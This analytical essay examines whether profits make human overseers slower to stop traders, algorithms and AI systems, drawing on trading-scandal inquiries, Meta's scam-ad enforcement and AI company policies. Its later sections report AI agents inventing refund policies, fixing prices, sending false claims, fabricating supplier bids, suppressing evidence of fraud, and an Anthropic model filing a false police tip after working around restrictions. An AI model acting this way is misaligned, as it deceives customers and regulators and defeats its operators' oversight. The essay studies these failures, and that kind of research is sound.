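*New research analyzes investor reaction to robo-advisors* (2021) describes an analysis of data from a large peer-to-peer lending company, where an automated adviser helps people invest in loans. Investors tended to adjust their use of the adviser in response to its recent performance, and often got worse results because they overreacted. They had their own money at stake and interfered too readily. However, good and bad results were not assigned at random, and using a tool less because it has done badly is different from questioning one that has done well.

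*Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2021) describes an experiment in which people traded shares online for three weeks. They traded freely in the first week, traded with the help of an algorithm in the second, and chose whether to use one in the third. Some participants could override the algorithm's decisions. Their later paper, *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (2023), reports that few people adopted an algorithm, but were more likely to if they could override it. This shows that investors value the power to intervene, but not whether earlier profits made them less willing to use it, because the researchers varied the algorithm's design rather than what participants had already earned from it.

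### A test of past and future profits

A randomised experiment could fill this gap if it separated profits that people had already received from those they still expected. Participants would all oversee the same simulated trading agent, and only the basis of their pay would differ. Over a run of steady gains, each would receive 20 dollars. Half would receive it as a share of the agent's profits, and the other half as a fixed fee, paid in the same amounts at the same times.

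The researchers would then randomly divide each half again. Some participants would receive a dollar for each further round that the agent ran and lose 10 dollars if it caused a tail loss. The others would receive a fixed fee and be told to protect an owner who faced the same gains and losses.

| | Fixed fee for later rounds | Share of later gains and losses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee so far | Comparison group | Effect of future earnings |
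| Share of profits so far | Effect of past gains | Combined effect |

Participants in all four groups should pause the agent when the chance of a tail loss in the next round exceeded 10 per cent, judging by average results alone. Those who disliked risk might pause sooner if their own money was at stake. If participants with a share of the profits waited for stronger warnings than the comparison group, the delay could not be a sensible response to the stakes. Participants in a further group could share in the gains but not the losses, as many employees with bonuses do. They would have a financial reason never to stop the agent, so the researchers could see how far professional duty restrained them.

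The agent's logs would contain warnings of varying strength at random points. The researchers would record how much of the log each participant read and whether they paused the agent, and would ask for a private estimate of the danger, with a small prize for accuracy. If people with a profit share read less of the log, the money would be affecting their search for evidence. If they read just as much but gave lower estimates, it would be affecting how they interpreted the evidence. If they gave the same estimates but paused the agent less often, that would suggest that, like the loan officers, they recognised the danger and accepted more of it.

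About 800 people, divided equally between the four main groups, would be enough to detect a moderate effect of past gains. If 50 per cent of people without a share of past profits paused the agent at a middling warning, compared with 40 per cent of people with a share, the experiment would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

A few dollars earned in an hour are a poor substitute for an income that someone has relied on for years. A company with many agents could run a longer version of the experiment by randomly choosing which overseers' bonuses would depend on their agents' profits for six months. It could then plant harmless false warnings in the logs and see who responded, much as the engineers in Gujarat made unannounced visits to check the auditors' readings.

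## Trading desks and trading algorithms whose profits were not questioned

Official inquiries into trading losses cover much of what the experiments leave out. The supervisors could stop a trader or an algorithm, the sums were large, and profits had often built up over months. Investigators could read emails and question the people involved. To count as evidence here, a case must show that a supervisor saw a warning, was able to act and held back because of the money. Most of the well-known cases meet only some of these conditions.

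### Société Générale and the profits nobody examined

In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet 49 billion euros on a rise in share indices. The bank closed the positions over three days and lost 6.4 billion euros, or 4.9 billion after subtracting a profit that Kerviel had hidden the year before. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains how this happened.

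Kerviel's job was to trade turbo warrants. These let customers bet on a share or index with mostly borrowed money, and they end early if the price crosses a set level. From July 2007 he also declared profits from proprietary trading, or trading on the bank's own account. He said he was buying rival banks' warrants when their prices were out of line with the market.

His declared earnings rose from 7 million euros in 2006 to 43 million in 2007, 59 per cent of his desk's total. No manager at any of the four levels above him examined his activity in detail or asked anyone else to. The inspectors later reconstructed his proprietary profits trade by trade.

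| Kerviel's trading profits in 2007 | Million euros | What his managers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Client trading | 18 | The amount |
| Proprietary profit that his stated strategy explains | 3 | The amount and a plausible source |
| Proprietary profit that it does not explain | 22 | The amount |
| Profit on hidden positions at the end of the year | About 1,500 | Nothing |

Another trader on the desk used the same strategy and made about 2 million euros. A manager who compared the two could have asked why Kerviel was reporting more than ten times as much.

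Kerviel's managers did not know about the hidden 1.5 billion, so it cannot have made them complacent. He entered 947 false trades that seemed to cancel out his real positions, and 115 pairs of false trades that concealed profits he had made. He also used the hidden money to improve his reported results. One of his portfolios had lost about 36 million euros on shares, but he moved 39 million of hidden profit into it and declared a gain.

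His managers did see the 43 million, which the inspectors list among the many warnings that managers failed to act on. In November 2007, the futures exchange Eurex asked about his strategy and mentioned that he had bought 6,000 contracts in two hours, worth nearly 1.2 billion euros, but his direct manager did nothing. Managers also overlooked unusual cash flows, high brokerage fees and incoherent explanations of accounting anomalies. The inspectors do not suggest that the profits led managers to miss the other warnings.

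The inspectors give five reasons why management did not detect the fraud: weak supervision by Kerviel's direct manager, too little help for that manager from the head of the wider department, tolerance of unauthorised bets that traders opened and closed within a day, inattention to alerts, and growth that had outpaced staffing. They do not list the managers' own pay as a reason.

The history of the desk supports this account. Kerviel's first manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. Before then, Kerviel approved the March results of his own main account and built up a hidden position of 5.5 billion euros. The new manager, who had no background in trading, checked the desk's net position against its limit but did not use the tools that listed individual trades and showed where profits came from. The inspectors believe those tools would have exposed the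 fraud. The position first grew large while Kerviel had no direct manager, before he had declared most of the profits that might have reassured a manager.

Two similar incidents allow a rough comparison of how managers treated Kerviel before and after his best results. In July 2005, his manager noticed that he had held about 10 million euros of Allianz shares overnight without a hedge, and reprimanded him informally. In October 2007, his unhedged shares pushed the desk 10 million euros over its risk limit, and his manager did not investigate. The weaker reaction would fit the idea that his profits had made managers more tolerant, but a different and less experienced manager was in charge by then, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

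Control staff outside the trading desk also let warnings pass. The inspectors counted 74 alerts from them about Kerviel's trades, 39 directly linked to the fraud. The staff generally followed their procedures, which meant asking about a discrepancy and making sure it disappeared. In January 2008, one employee asked Kerviel about a very large exposure and later admitted not understanding his answer. The market risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed the anomalies to recurring problems with recording trades. This resembles approval fatigue more than reluctance to give up income, because these employees were trying to clear a queue of mismatches.

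Profit may still have influenced Kerviel's managers. The bank's investigation could have missed this because the bank was investigating itself, and its inspectors were mainly looking for failed controls and could not question his first manager, who had left. But the evidence they published points to missing and inexperienced supervision. The case is also an imperfect guide to overseeing an agent, because the overseer may be able to read a complete log of the agent's trades, whereas Kerviel's managers saw a position that false trades had made look small, and he supported his explanations with seven forged emails.

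### UBS and the congratulations

In September 2011, the Swiss bank UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in London, had lost 2.3 billion dollars on unauthorised bets that he too had hidden behind false trades. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then regulated British finance, fined the bank 29.7 million pounds. According to the FSA's *Final Notice* (2012), Adoboli's desk had revenue of 9 million dollars in all of 2010, 21 million in the first quarter of 2011 and 52 million in the second. The desk's managers did not ask where the increase came from.

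They had reason to expect some growth, because the desk joined a new division in April 2011 and received higher risk limits. But revenue grew several times more than the limits did, and the first jump came before the move. Product Control, the finance team that validated traders' profits, did not seek a detailed explanation either, although the desk's reported end-of-day positions could not account for the revenue.

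Between 23 June and 15 July, the desk exceeded its risk limits four times. On one occasion, its supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit, told them they needed permission from him or the division's global head to exceed the limits, and informed his own supervisor. On another, Adoboli asked for permission to hold a position overnight above his limit. Nobody took specific action over the other two breaches or investigated the reasons for them in any detail. The FSA concluded that supervisors had not actively discouraged risk-taking, because the desk could break its limits without being disciplined.

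The congratulations are the clearest sign in these inquiries that profit softened a supervisor's response. He probably would not have opened with praise if the desk had lost the same amount. But he did remind the traders of the rule, and the FSA describes no breach on a losing day for comparison. It is also unclear whether profit was part of the reason two breaches drew no response.

Much of the FSA's explanation concerns disorganisation. The desk's former supervisor had sat near the traders, while the new one worked in the United States. Reports of cancelled, amended and late trades in exchange-traded funds still went to the former supervisor. The equivalent report for futures did not work until 26 August, and then it went only to the traders.

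The operations staff, who processed and reconciled trades, saw their job as helping traders to clear up errors. They saw many errors from this desk and seem to have stopped treating them as unusual. According to the FSA, some middle-office staff also hoped to become traders, which may have made them less willing to challenge traders. This ambition is a kind of financial motive, but it does not depend on how much money a particular desk is making.

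After Société Générale announced its loss in 2008, UBS reviewed its own controls, and the reviewers suggested a closer look at the business in which Adoboli worked. In December 2010 the bank decided this was unnecessary because a recent audit had covered the desk. Investigators later found unauthorised trading, on a much smaller scale, going back to December 2008. It went undetected throughout 2010, when the desk made only 9 million dollars. A surge in profits therefore cannot explain why supervisors missed it that year, though it could have added to their neglect in 2011.

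John Hughes, the most senior trader on the desk, knew about some of the deception. In January 2011 he learned that Adoboli kept a secret reserve of profits, which Adoboli called the "Umbrella", to use on bad days. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over from the FSA, later banned Hughes from the industry. According to its *Final Notice* (2014), he felt "a bit sick" when he found out, but he supported the idea within three weeks. He then suggested how much of a day's profit to put into the reserve, and in April he asked for some of the reserve to cover a loss of his own. He later said that he had been "lying every day" to management, and that he believed nobody above him knew.

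Hughes recognised the problem, could have reported it, and later explained why he had not, so his case comes closer to meeting the test than the supervisors' cases do. He gained from the hidden profits, which protected his own results. But he told the FCA that he kept quiet partly because he was complicit, and he expected to lose his job if the bank found out. Fear of punishment is different from reluctance to give up income, although using the money helped to create that fear. An overseer who knowingly lets an agent keep one improper profit could also become afraid to report the next one.

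### Two Sigma and a weakness that staff had reported

Two Sigma, an investment firm in New York, trades on price forecasts from computer models. These models are closer to autonomous agents than a rogue trader is, because they influence a long series of trades without a person choosing each one. In 2019, employees pointed out that the firm had weak controls over the models' parameters, the settings that determine how a model behaves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described what followed in a 2025 order against the firm.

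From 2021 to 2023, an employee at Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to the firm's models without the firm noticing. As a result, some of its funds earned over 400 million dollars more than they would have, and others earned 165 million less. Two Sigma later repaid the clients whose funds had earned less.

The authorities have since accused a former employee, Jian Wu, of fraud. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he told Two Sigma his models produced unique forecasts, when he had altered at least fourteen of them to copy the forecasts of the firm's other models. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he also tested models on misleading data and received inflated pay of about $23 million for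 a year. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, which are only allegations.

The 2025 order attributes the firm's failure to fix the controls to a lack of consensus, not to profit. Wu blamed the weak controls on a feud between the firm's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel, in a filing quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). He has an obvious interest in blaming the firm, but such a feud could make it harder for staff to agree on a repair. According to a filing Bloomberg also cites, the tension was preventing employees from fully carrying out important projects.

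The extra 400 million dollars cannot explain why the firm did nothing at first, because employees had raised the problem about two years before the unauthorised changes began. The firm's earlier profits might have made the repair seem less urgent, but there is no direct evidence that they did. The cost of pausing trading is not a convincing explanation either, because the firm could have restricted who could change a parameter without interrupting trading, so it probably had little income to lose.

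After 2021, the good results may have helped hide the changes. Funds that do better than expected draw fewer complaints than funds that do worse, and clients in the weaker funds could not have known that an employee had altered the models. If bad results would have led the firm to inspect the models sooner, profit delayed the discovery without making anyone less willing to act on a warning they had seen.

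The order also found that Two Sigma's separation agreements penalised departing employees for complaining to regulators, which broke an SEC rule against impeding people from contacting the agency. In 2023 the SEC found that D. E. Shaw, another quantitative investment firm, had broken the same rule. These agreements made regulators less likely to hear about problems that the firms had failed to fix, but they are not evidence that profits made anyone reluctant to act.

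### Knight Capital and an algorithm that was losing money

People can also fail to stop an algorithm that is losing money, as happened at the American broker Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Knight's automated router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of the router's eight servers. When that server received certain orders, it ran old code that kept sending trades without checking whether it had already filled them.

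According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million on the resulting positions.

An internal system at Knight sent employees 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit, and its figures could fall behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

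They had no procedure for such an emergency, and nothing stopped the router automatically. One trading group elsewhere in the firm had strategies that shut down when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, so Knight knew how to build such a control.

The router normally handled about 1 per cent or more of trading in listed American shares, so stopping it would have cost Knight revenue. But the SEC describes a technology team trying to find the fault, and gives no sign that anyone kept the router running to protect that revenue. Knight's staff were mainly unable, rather than unwilling, to intervene quickly.

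If the old code had made money that morning, it would probably have run for at least as long, because the same controls would have been missing. An investigator might then have blamed the profit for the delay in stopping it. So when nobody stops a profitable algorithm, that alone is weak evidence that profit was the cause.

The difference between Knight's 45 minutes and the months that Kerviel and Adoboli went undetected also doesn't show that losses make people act faster. Knight's positions were visible from the start. Adoboli hid losing positions as well as profits, and his supervisors missed both.

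### When high profits lead to questions

Well-documented cases of someone stopping a profitable strategy are hard to find, but at least one firm has had a rule for doing so. Virtu, an American high-speed trading firm, stated in a filing that its risk system would lock any strategy whose revenues went outside preset limits and alert management. The broker Themis Trading quoted the passage on its blog and took it to mean that Virtu would shut down a strategy for making too much money.

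Such a rule makes sense because an algorithm that suddenly earns far more than expected may have taken larger positions than its designers intended, or may be using a wrong price. The excess profit can be the first visible sign of a fault that will later cause a loss.

In its annual report for 2025, Virtu describes risk controls that lock a strategy until someone resets it by hand. The company accepts that its safeguards can sometimes prevent it from "earning outsized returns" when markets are extremely volatile, but considers the trade-off necessary. The written policy shows that a company built on automated trading is prepared to give up some profit for safety, though it does not prove that people follow the policy when a strategy is doing well.

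A lock also changes the default. Unlike the hypothetical trading firm's agent, a locked strategy stays off until someone restarts it. An overseer pleased with its past profits might still restart it too readily, but she would have to do so deliberately.

In Kerviel's case, rising income prompted an investigation by Fimat, a Société Générale subsidiary that handled many of his trades, but not by his managers. In November 2007, Fimat noticed that one of its own desks was earning much more than before and began to check whether the trades behind the increase complied with the rules. The investigators suggested contacting Société Générale about the growth in the bank's orders, but Fimat's management thought this was premature because they hadn't finished investigating. The investigation was still unfinished when Société Générale discovered the fraud.

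Kerviel's main account generated 6.2 million euros in brokerage fees in 2007, most of which went to Fimat, so the company was questioning a source of its income. Its management may have delayed contacting the bank out of ordinary caution or reluctance to upset a valuable customer. Either way, Fimat's higher earnings led it to look more closely at trades that the bank's own managers had left alone.

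Kerviel seems to have expected a very large profit to attract attention. He declared a profit of 43 million euros and hid about 1.5 billion, an amount that would have revealed how much he was betting. If he judged his managers correctly, profits reassure supervisors only while the profits look achievable. An agent that earned ten times its usual income in a week might then face more questions than one that made a steady, modest profit, even if the second agent carried a hidden risk of a rare but large loss.

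### The cases that leave no report

Because inquiries follow disasters, published cases exaggerate how often supervisors fail to question a strange profit. Suppose 1,000 trading desks report a sudden jump in profit and 20 of them are hiding a dangerous position. Supervisors question 90 per cent of the desks, and questioning always exposes the danger, so they catch 18 of the 20 in time. The other two positions cause enormous losses, and both official inquiries describe profits that nobody questioned, even though supervisors questioned 90 per cent of the desks.

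If supervisors had questioned only half of the desks, there would be ten disasters, and each inquiry would describe the same failure. A reader of the reports cannot tell careful supervisors from careless ones without knowing how many desks there were. Even knowing that number would not show whether profits made supervisors less willing to ask questions, because they might have questioned unprofitable desks at the same rate.

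Inquiries also leave out supervisors who asked no questions and were lucky. In the example, supervisors left 100 desks alone, and 98 of them had nothing to hide. In reality, some traders will also close dangerous positions at a profit before anyone finds out. Such cases would support the claim that profits discourage questions, if anyone could count them, so it is unclear whether published cases make the effect of profit look larger or smaller than it is.

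Investigators' knowledge of the outcome can affect their judgement too. Société Générale's inspectors concluded that the size of Kerviel's earnings should have alerted his superiors, but his 25 million euros of proprietary profit ranked only 15th among the 143 traders in his division. His profit stood out only when compared with his 2006 results or the strategy he claimed to be using, and a manager would have had to make that comparison without knowing that it mattered.

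The bank's inspectors also examined 315 other employees whose trades or records matched warning signs from Kerviel's case, such as abnormal growth in results, few holidays or letters from exchanges. They found that none had used his methods to commit fraud. This makes his managers' inaction a little easier to understand, because most people with similar warning signs were not doing what he did. But the inspectors were looking for his techniques, so they might have missed a permitted strategy with a hidden tail risk.

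A better test would cover every breach of a risk limit at a bank over several years, whether or not it led to a disaster. The bank could record whether each trade had made or lost money at the time of the breach and whether a supervisor had demanded an explanation. If supervisors let profitable breaches pass more often than losing ones of the same size, that would be evidence that profit made them less willing to intervene.

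## How businesses act when restricting an AI system would cost them revenue

The trading cases mostly involved people who deceived their employers. An autonomous agent can also break rules to make money without being told to, and its operator must then decide whether to give up income that the misconduct helped to produce. Researchers have begun to study how agents behave when instructed to make a profit. Most of the evidence on how companies make this decision involves other AI systems, such as chatbots and advertising software.

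### Agents told to make a profit

In an April 2026 working paper, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied 20 AI models that each ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year. They worked with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in realistic business operations. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, the researchers asked the agents to maximise profit without telling them to cut corners or forbidding it. Each agent started with 500 dollars and a few snacks and drinks, then had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market in groups of four and could email their competitors.

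Agents invented company policies to avoid giving refunds, and some agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which broke up when one discovered another was undercutting the agreed prices. The agents also had to pay for the computing they used. To save money, some began to reject most refund requests, often without reading them, and an operator who looked only at the accounts would have seen costs fall.

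Soltes and Jung collected examples of misconduct but did not measure how common it was. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, counted it in 2,583 emails between agents from 20 runs of the competitive version, which involved 13 models. They classed 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned because they contained a threat, manipulation, an attempt to fix prices or a false factual claim. Misaligned emails appeared in every run, and 59 of the 79 simulated businesses sent at least one. About 65 per cent of the misaligned emails were false claims and 21 per cent involved collusion.

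The email study only partly supports Soltes's claim that the misconduct was deliberate. Li and colleagues had records of the agent's reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, and 33 of those records showed the agent explicitly forming a misaligned intention. Under their main classification, none of the 131 false claims with a reasoning record showed such an intention. The records were only summaries, so some intentions may be missing. Many of the false claims were about payments, which the agents could have checked against their own bank records.

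Virtu guards against faults by locking strategies that bring in unexpected revenue, but an unusually profitable month can also be a sign of misconduct. Suppose an honest trading agent has a 5 per cent chance of earning 50 per cent more than usual in a given month, and one that is breaking rules has a 15 per cent chance. An overseer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that her agent was breaking rules should raise that estimate to 43 per cent after such a month.

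Nobody has measured those chances for real agents, and the simulations give mixed evidence. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, set a record average final balance of $11,182 in the vending test while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). But when Li and colleagues ranked 12 models by their earnings when working alone, the ranking had almost no relation to how often the models sent misaligned emails in competition. Because that comparison is between models, it does not show whether a single agent behaves worse in its most profitable months, which is what an overseer would want to know. For the hypothetical trading firm, a sudden, unexplained rise in profit is therefore a better reason to inspect the agent than high earnings alone.

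Steady earnings can also come from misconduct. Fortune (2025) describes a working paper from the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology in which AI trading agents in simulated markets colluded to fix prices and profited collectively. An overseer who waited for an unusual jump in income would miss collusion that had been going on since the first day.

An inspection needs evidence that the agent cannot remove. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario where they acted as agents with the task of maximising a company's profit, and most suppressed evidence of fraud and violent crime to protect it. An overseer at a trading firm, for example, would be safer relying on her broker's records than on a log that the agent can edit.

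Testing an agent by itself may miss misconduct that depends on the other agents it deals with. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates 90 days of trade among six agents that run coffee farms, roasters and retailers. When the roasters had revenue targets, whether misconduct occurred depended on the other business as well as on the agent that proposed it. Li and colleagues found that the odds of an agent sending a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent it a misaligned email. A trading agent could therefore pass a test that simulates a market crash and still collude with another agent that is willing to.

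The vending and coffee businesses earned no real money, so these experiments give operators a reason to inspect profitable agents but don't show whether operators do so. Real agent-run shops have so far been small. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven agent-run vending machines in company offices, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In *Project Vend*, Anthropic let its model Claude run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Both companies were trying to learn how agents fail, and neither depended on the income.

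Larger businesses have more revenue at stake. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its AI assistant, Sparky, spent about 35 per cent more than those who did not, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. Those shoppers may have been bigger spenders anyway, and the figure is not evidence that Walmart ignored a warning about Sparky. But managers could weigh the figure against any proposal to make the assistant less persuasive.

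### Meta and the cost of blocking scams

Internal documents from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, show how a company can put a price on intervention. Reuters reported on them in November and December 2025, in articles included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta uses automated systems to estimate the chance that an advertiser is committing fraud. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an AI-generated database entry that does not represent the organisation's official views, classes these as AI systems that predict and classify. They do not plan their own work as autonomous agents do, but the comparison is still useful because Meta received the advertisers' money and could decide how readily its systems would act against them.

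Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95 per cent certain of fraud. That threshold would make sense for a company that could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, and that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters alone. But Meta could also charge suspicious advertisers more. According to Meta, tests of this policy showed fewer reports of scams and a slight fall in advertising revenue. The higher prices offset some of the income Meta lost by selling fewer scam advertisements.

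In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about 135 million dollars, according to a February document. The manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers counted towards the limit. Meta earned an estimated 3.5 billion dollars every six months from the scam advertisements that carried the most legal risk, according to another document. Even if the team had made no mistakes, the limit would have allowed it to block only about 4 per cent of that revenue.

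Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the 0.15 per cent figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said that the documents gave a selective view and that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent over 18 months. Meta's targets partly support his claim about the limit. Executives planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and other prohibited goods from an estimated 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, a far larger cut than 0.15 per cent. However, Meta may have expected other advertisers to replace some of the lost income.

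The documents also suggest that Meta required more warnings before it acted against its biggest customers. It would not block a small advertiser until others had flagged it for financial fraud at least eight times, whereas some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. Large advertisers run more advertisements, which could explain part of the gap. The figures also come from different documents, which may count violations differently. Comparing strikes per thousand advertisements would be fairer, but that adjustment alone probably would not account for a difference of more than sixtyfold.

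Meta's sales to advertisers in China exceeded 18 billion dollars in 2024, and the company calculated that about 19 per cent came from scams and other banned content. A dedicated team reduced that share to 9 per cent in the second half of the year. At 2024 sales, that ten-point drop was equivalent to about 1.8 billion dollars a year. According to a document from late 2024, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 per cent.

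Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Reuters could not establish exactly what part Zuckerberg played. But inability is an unlikely explanation, because the team had just shown that Meta could halve the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that when enforcement staff proposed shutting down fraudulent accounts, Meta sought assurance that its growth teams would not object "given the revenue impact".

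Meta's decisions about scam advertisements put future income at stake, so they are evidence about how the prospect of losing income affects a company's willingness to intervene, not about the effect of money already earned. They also show people weighing the money openly, so complacency or self-deception isn't needed to explain the decisions. Meta expected regulatory fines of up to 1 billion dollars, much less than it earned from the advertisements, while the victims of the scams bore most of the harm.

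The threat of regulation could make acting against scams a way to protect revenue. In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of all advertisers, which would probably have reduced fraud but also cost revenue. It responded with a burst of enforcement against scams, according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

### OpenAI and the flattering update

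A popular product can be hard to restrict even before anyone calculates its revenue. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The update flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how it came to release a sycophantic model update. Its training had given weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its formal evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people in the trial were more likely to return to the new version every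 day.

Like an agent's profits, the usage figures could have influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update in two ways. They were evidence that people found the model helpful, and they suggested that the product would be more successful. OpenAI says it relied on the evidence of helpfulness because it had no test for flattery that could outweigh the good results. The figures made it easier to dismiss a vague warning from experts, but no published evidence shows that anyone released the update to protect revenue.

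OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but this is not strong evidence that it would give up much income for safety. ChatGPT stayed available while the company restored the previous version, and OpenAI did not report a loss of revenue. The update had also been out for only a few days, so it had little time to build up a record of profit. Operators who can return an agent to an earlier version give up less revenue than those who must switch it off.

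### Restrictions that companies accepted

Some companies have restricted their AI systems without being forced to. In July 2026, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, according to police officials cited in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic's October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes this and other unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

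Nobody pays Anthropic to run those evaluations, so the suspension probably cost it little or no revenue directly. The suspension may have made testing slower or less realistic, and a delay in testing could postpone a product. The case is useful but limited evidence of willingness to intervene, because Anthropic imposed a broad restriction after modest harm, but did so when its own income was not at stake.

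The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, though the previous model had scored only 33 per cent. The change may have made the model less attractive to customers who wanted it for security work, but Moonshot gave no estimate of lost sales. It also made the choice before release, when the model was not yet earning any income. Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, and could then no longer switch off every copy.

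Anthropic's dispute with the US government is a better example of a costly restriction. The company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or buy nothing.

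In this case Anthropic, whose revenue was growing rapidly, accepted a real risk of losing some of it. That counts against the claim that commercial success always makes a business unwilling to restrict its product. But Anthropic was keeping an existing restriction, which is easier than interrupting a system that already earns money. Keeping it may also have pleased other customers and Anthropic's own staff, so the net effect on revenue is unknown.

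### Anthropic's changing promise to pause

In 2023, when investors valued Anthropic at about $4 billion, the company publicly committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its models became too capable for it to keep safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this commitment with public goals that the company grades itself against, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post. Anthropic Lies' *Longitudinal review*, by an anonymous critic, also describes a move from hard commitments to public goals.

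Time reported in February 2026 that, under its new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Because both conditions must hold, a company that is behind could continue development despite the same risk.

The title of the Tech Trenches post suggests that Anthropic's promise became too expensive to keep, which fits with the company dropping it as it grew. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors moving ahead. Removing a promise is also different from ignoring a warning that would have triggered it. Separating the two explanations would require seeing how Anthropic responded if its main competitors agreed to pause. A company worried only about competition should be willing to join them, while one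 that mainly wanted to protect its income might still hesitate.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned sale of shares to the public, describes the company's legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members, like an overseer on a flat salary, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. However, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to value its shares less highly.

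Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have circumvented some of them, ABC News reported. Its models increasingly do its research, including its safety research, and it warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also expects that measuring how well its models are aligned may become harder. Nolan notes that the filing also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements make it hard to argue that the company is unaware of the danger, but they don't show what it would do about a warning, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

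Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow down alone. He also thinks the company understates its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal business. If he is right, investors' expectations could be affecting how Anthropic talks about pausing before they affect what it does.

The cost of a pause to Anthropic depends on what it pauses. Mowshowitz puts its revenue at 16.8 billion dollars for the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.3 billion a week. Withdrawing every model for a week would put most of that at risk. Pausing only the training of new models would cause a much smaller immediate loss, because the current ones would stay on sale. The company also had about 131 billion dollars in hand, enough to survive a short interruption. But it has committed roughly 800 billion to computing and needs future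 revenue to pay for that, so a long pause would be harder to afford.

### How competition raises the price of a pause

A business that pauses for a week loses a week's income. If it has competitors, it can also lose customers, who may not come back. For a company that develops AI, a pause can also slow its progress. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to speed up the development of better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. If that is true, even a short delay could affect revenue for years.

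Pausing the agent for a week to inspect it would cost the trading firm 23,000 dollars. Over a one-month horizon, the pause is worthwhile only if the chance that the agent is unsafe is above 3.3 per cent. If a competitor would use that week to take over trades worth another 23,000 dollars to the firm, the total cost doubles and the threshold rises to 6.6 per cent.

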